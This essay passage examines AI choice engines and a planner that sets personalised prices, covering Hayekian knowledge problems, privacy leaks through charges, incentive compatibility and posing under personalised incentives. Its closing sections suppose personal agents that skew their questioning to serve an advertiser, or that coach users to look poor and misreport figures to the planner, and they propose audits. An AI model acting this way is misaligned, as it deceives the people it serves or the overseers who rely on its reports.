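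The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. On its reading, liberals from Mill to Hayek defended free choice because the person choosing knows best, and AI undermines that defense by being better informed than the chooser. If Ana's knowledge of her own interests were the only reason to leave her alone, a planner with a good enough model would have no reason to do so. Sunstein's appeal to autonomy and dignity gives him a partial answer, since neither depends on her being right. But this answer also limits what the engine may do when Ana understands its advice and orders the pizza anyway.

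Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman doubt that planners can know enough to correct people's biases. Their article *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) applies Hayek's argument against central planning to policies meant to do this. In *Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2010), a separately published introduction to the article, they grant that policymakers could improve people's lives by those people's own standards if they knew everyone's true preferences and biases, and the situations in which the biases show up. Without that knowledge, they argue, the policies may make people's decisions worse.

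In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, Rizzo and Whitman (2021) reply to Sunstein that experts at best know something about particular types of people in particular circumstances. This is a strong objection to a uniform soda tax but a weaker one to a personal agent, which studies one person and doesn't have to generalise from a laboratory to a nation. But in *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking*, Rizzo and Whitman (2019) also stress local and tacit knowledge. Ana may not be able to explain why a quiet evening with a pizza matters so much after a meeting with her manager, and her agent may never ask.

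They also argue, much as Buchanan might, that if people form preferences only as they choose, the planner has no standard for calling a choice a mistake. Thoma replies that preferences aren't the only standard. Ana may have no ranking of two pension plans until somebody asks, but she already wants to avoid poverty. If she misreads a decimal point and chooses a plan that would leave her poor, the planner can call that choice a mistake because it conflicts with what she already wanted.

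### What one glass of wine discloses

Parson would protect privacy mainly by dividing the work between the planner and a personal agent, which he calls Mini-Max. The agent would hold detailed information about the person and keep most of it from the planner, passing on only what bears on the person's purchases and on how other people's transactions affect that person. But elsewhere he suspects that people would have hardly more privacy from the planner than from an all-knowing god.

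Even for a single purchase, "only what bears on the purchase" can cover a lot of information. When the drinker orders a £5 glass of wine, the planner might adjust the price for four different reasons, and each requires different information.

| Reason for the adjustment | What the agent would pass on | What this discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to other people | Whether he is likely to drive or become violent | His plans for the evening, and perhaps his past |
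| Harm to himself that he neglects | The size of that harm | A health problem, weak self-control or both |
| Giving more weight to the worst off | An income band, or a weight based on it | Roughly how poor he is |
| Sharing the gains between him and the bar | The most he would pay | How badly he wants the drink |

A person's agent can keep much of his information from the planner by doing the calculation itself. To correct for the harm he does himself by drinking, it could send one number, such as £1.80, instead of his blood tests and the message in which he swore to cut down. If the formula is public, an observer knows that this number is the harm from the glass multiplied by the share of that harm he neglects. But £1.80 could be 30 per cent of £6 or 60 per cent of £3, so the observer can't tell from the number alone whether he has a bad liver or poor self-control.

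More purchases remove the doubt. If a packet of crisps does everybody about 50p of harm and he pays a charge of 15p, that implies he neglects 30 per cent of later harm. The wine therefore does him £6 of harm, and anyone who knows that the usual figure is £3 can guess that something is wrong with his health, even though the agent passed on two prices and no medical information.

If every personal charge on a glass were rounded to £1 or £2, a person charged £2 would share that charge with many others, so it would reveal less about him. But some people would pay slightly too much and others too little. The agent could also hide the charge from the bar by collecting it separately, though a person with present bias would take less notice of a charge collected at the end of the month. The planner could also drop some of its aims. To share out the gains from every sale, it needs a record of the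 most he would pay for each thing he buys, which is very intimate. A planner that only taxed pollution would not need that record.

### Posing as someone else

If prices depend on the model, people have a reason to distort it. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £9 for a bottle, the shop would accept £5, and the planner splits the difference by setting the price at £7. If the buyer convinces his agent that he would pay only £6, the price falls to £5.50 and he saves £1.50. Similarly, if the planner charges poorer people less, everyone has a reason to appear poorer than they are.

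Economists call a rule incentive compatible if nobody can do better by misrepresenting their preferences than by being honest. The classic example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a lamp is worth £50 to Ana. She can't do better than bidding £50. If the highest other bid is £40, she pays £40 whatever she bids above that, and if she bids £35 to save money, she loses a lamp that would have left her £10 better off. If the highest other bid is £55 and she bids £60, she wins but pays £5 more than the lamp is worth to her.

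The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends this to more complicated decisions by charging each person for the loss their participation causes everyone else. It maximises the sum of people's welfare, which seems to suit Parson's planner. It also works with unequal weights, as long as people's reports can't change their own weights. But a planner that favours the worst off has to find out who they are, and anyone who can pass for poor gains a larger weight.

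Charging people for their own good creates another difficulty, because the mechanism assumes that they know what they want and pursue it. A drinker at the bar wants the next glass, so it suits him to report that his self-control is excellent, though he may be glad to tell the truth at breakfast. No payment rule can make honesty his best choice at both times, because he wants different outcomes at each.

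Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, offer some reassurance about posing. They study a regulator who pays people to choose a greener option, such as cycling, and pays more to people who need more persuasion. A keen cyclist would therefore like to pass for a driver. In earlier models he could just say that he was one. Here the regulator ignores what he says and infers his type from his past choices, so he has to take the car often enough to look like a driver. The benefit of posing is

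advantage = gain from better offers − cost of acting against his own preferences

Araldo and colleagues proved a limit on the gain. In round t,

gain ≤ R √((t − 1)D / 2)

R is the difference, for somebody who is posing, between the expected value of the largest and the smallest payment. D measures how much a single choice can help the regulator tell an honest person from someone posing. In round one the regulator has seen nothing, so the gain is zero. If posing costs at least C in every round, it can't pay while

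t < 1 + (2/D)(C/R)²

With R at £1, C at 50p and D at 0.02, the right-hand side is 26, so the regulator is safe for 25 rounds. If C is 10p, the right-hand side is 2, and the guarantee covers only the first round.

A smaller D lengthens the safe period, so a regulator who finds it hard to tell people apart may be harder to fool. The effect may be weaker than it sounds, because posing as somebody very like yourself is also easier.

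Araldo and colleagues tested the idea with simulated travellers based on choices that Londoners had made between cycling, public transport and driving. Travellers received nothing, 10p or 90p for cycling, depending on their type. They gained by posing as another type when the regulator accepted whatever they claimed, but lost more than they gained when it learned from their behaviour.

The mathematical guarantee covers only the early rounds, but a planner would deal with the same people for decades. People can also gain more from some deceptions than they lose. Araldo and colleagues cite research that found some people worked less to qualify for a subsidy. The most doubtful assumption for Parson's planner is that a person picks one false identity and keeps it, because people can't plan a more complex deception. That is reasonable for a commuter acting alone, but a commuter with a personal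 agent could have it calculate exactly which three trips a month to take by car to mislead the planner.

### Choosing under observation

People may also disguise what they want because they dislike being watched, even if they gain no money by it. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, imagine Alice choosing between three political blogs. She prefers the first but knows that somebody is recording her choice, so she reads another to mislead the observer about her politics.

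Cummings and colleagues assume that Alice is perfectly rational, has a definite ranking of the blogs and always prefers to reveal less. They prove that any choices she makes are compatible with any ranking she might have. The observer can't learn more by choosing which menus to offer her, and the result still holds if she worries about seeming to have something to hide. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion by allowing people to make every possible kind of error, whereas Alice makes none.

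The result rests on letting her feelings about privacy take almost any form. Cummings and colleagues show that a stricter assumption makes her choices informative again. Suppose that choosing x is worth

u(x) − the sum of v(x, y) over every option y that she passes up

Here u(x) is how much Alice likes x, and v(x, y) is how much she minds revealing that she ranks x above y. Suppose she picks a novel over a newspaper, but switches to the newspaper when the shop adds a gossip magazine. She must then mind revealing that she prefers the novel to the magazine more than she minds revealing that she prefers the newspaper to it. Choices that implied a circular series of such comparisons would refute the assumption, but an observer still has to decide whether the assumption is true of Alice.

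The theorem doesn't show that people distort their choices much in practice, though Cummings and colleagues mention a survey in which 85 per cent of adult internet users had taken steps to avoid surveillance. It does suggest why an observer might prefer to watch secretly. If Ana knows a planner is watching, she may buy certain books because she wants it to see her buying them. A planner that watched her secretly would get better data, but she couldn't correct a model she didn't know about.

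The agent's discretion helps keep the model accurate as well as private. If Ana is sure her agent won't pass on the title of a book, she has less reason to choose a different book. This works only as long as she trusts the agent, and one leak could make years of later data less reliable.

### Whom the personal agent serves

Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, warns that self-interested actors might use choice engines to exploit people's biases. A personal agent would give them an unusually good opportunity, since its supplier may have other customers. Suppose the firm that supplies the drinker's agent also sells advertising to a wine merchant. Without falsifying anything, the firm could have the agent ask about drinking on Friday evenings, when people are inclined to defend their habits, and never on Saturday mornings. The drinker's model would then show less regret,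 and his charge would fall. If this took 10p off each of a billion glasses a year, drinkers would pay £100 million less in charges, and some would spend the savings on more wine.

Parson worries about a similar problem with the central planner. Anyone who could skew its decisions even slightly might become enormously rich, and its apparent neutrality would help to hide the manipulation. He would limit political control to a few broad settings that are hard to use to one firm's advantage. This limit wouldn't protect the personal agents, because somebody could shift millions of individual models by a few pence each without touching those settings.

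A conflict can also arise between two people with the same supplier. If Ana and her neighbour both want to rent the same flat, their supplier may know the most that each would pay. A human lawyer would normally have to turn one of them down. A supplier that serves half the country can't do that, so it would have to keep its agents from sharing information and let outsiders check that they don't.

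People could pay for their agents directly, or the state could pay suppliers a flat fee for each person, so that suppliers earn nothing from what people buy. Ana should also be able to take her model to another firm. An agent from a different supplier could occasionally question her from scratch and compare its results with the existing model. If agents from the wine merchant's partner kept finding less regret about drinking than other suppliers' agents did, an inspector would have reason to investigate the partner's agents.

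An agent that served only Ana would also cause trouble, because it could coach her to look poor, plan false car journeys for her and report whatever lowered her bills. The planner could demand her full records to prevent this, but the division of labour would then protect nothing. Accountants face the same conflict between a client and a tax office. They may keep a client's secrets and claim every allowance the client is due, but they may not sign a false return. A personal agent could follow the same rule. It could refuse to tell the planner why Ana's charge is £1.80, but it could not report £1.20 when it believed the figure was £1.80. An inspector chosen by neither the planner nor the supplier could check a random sample of these figures against the agents' private records, and report only whether they matched.
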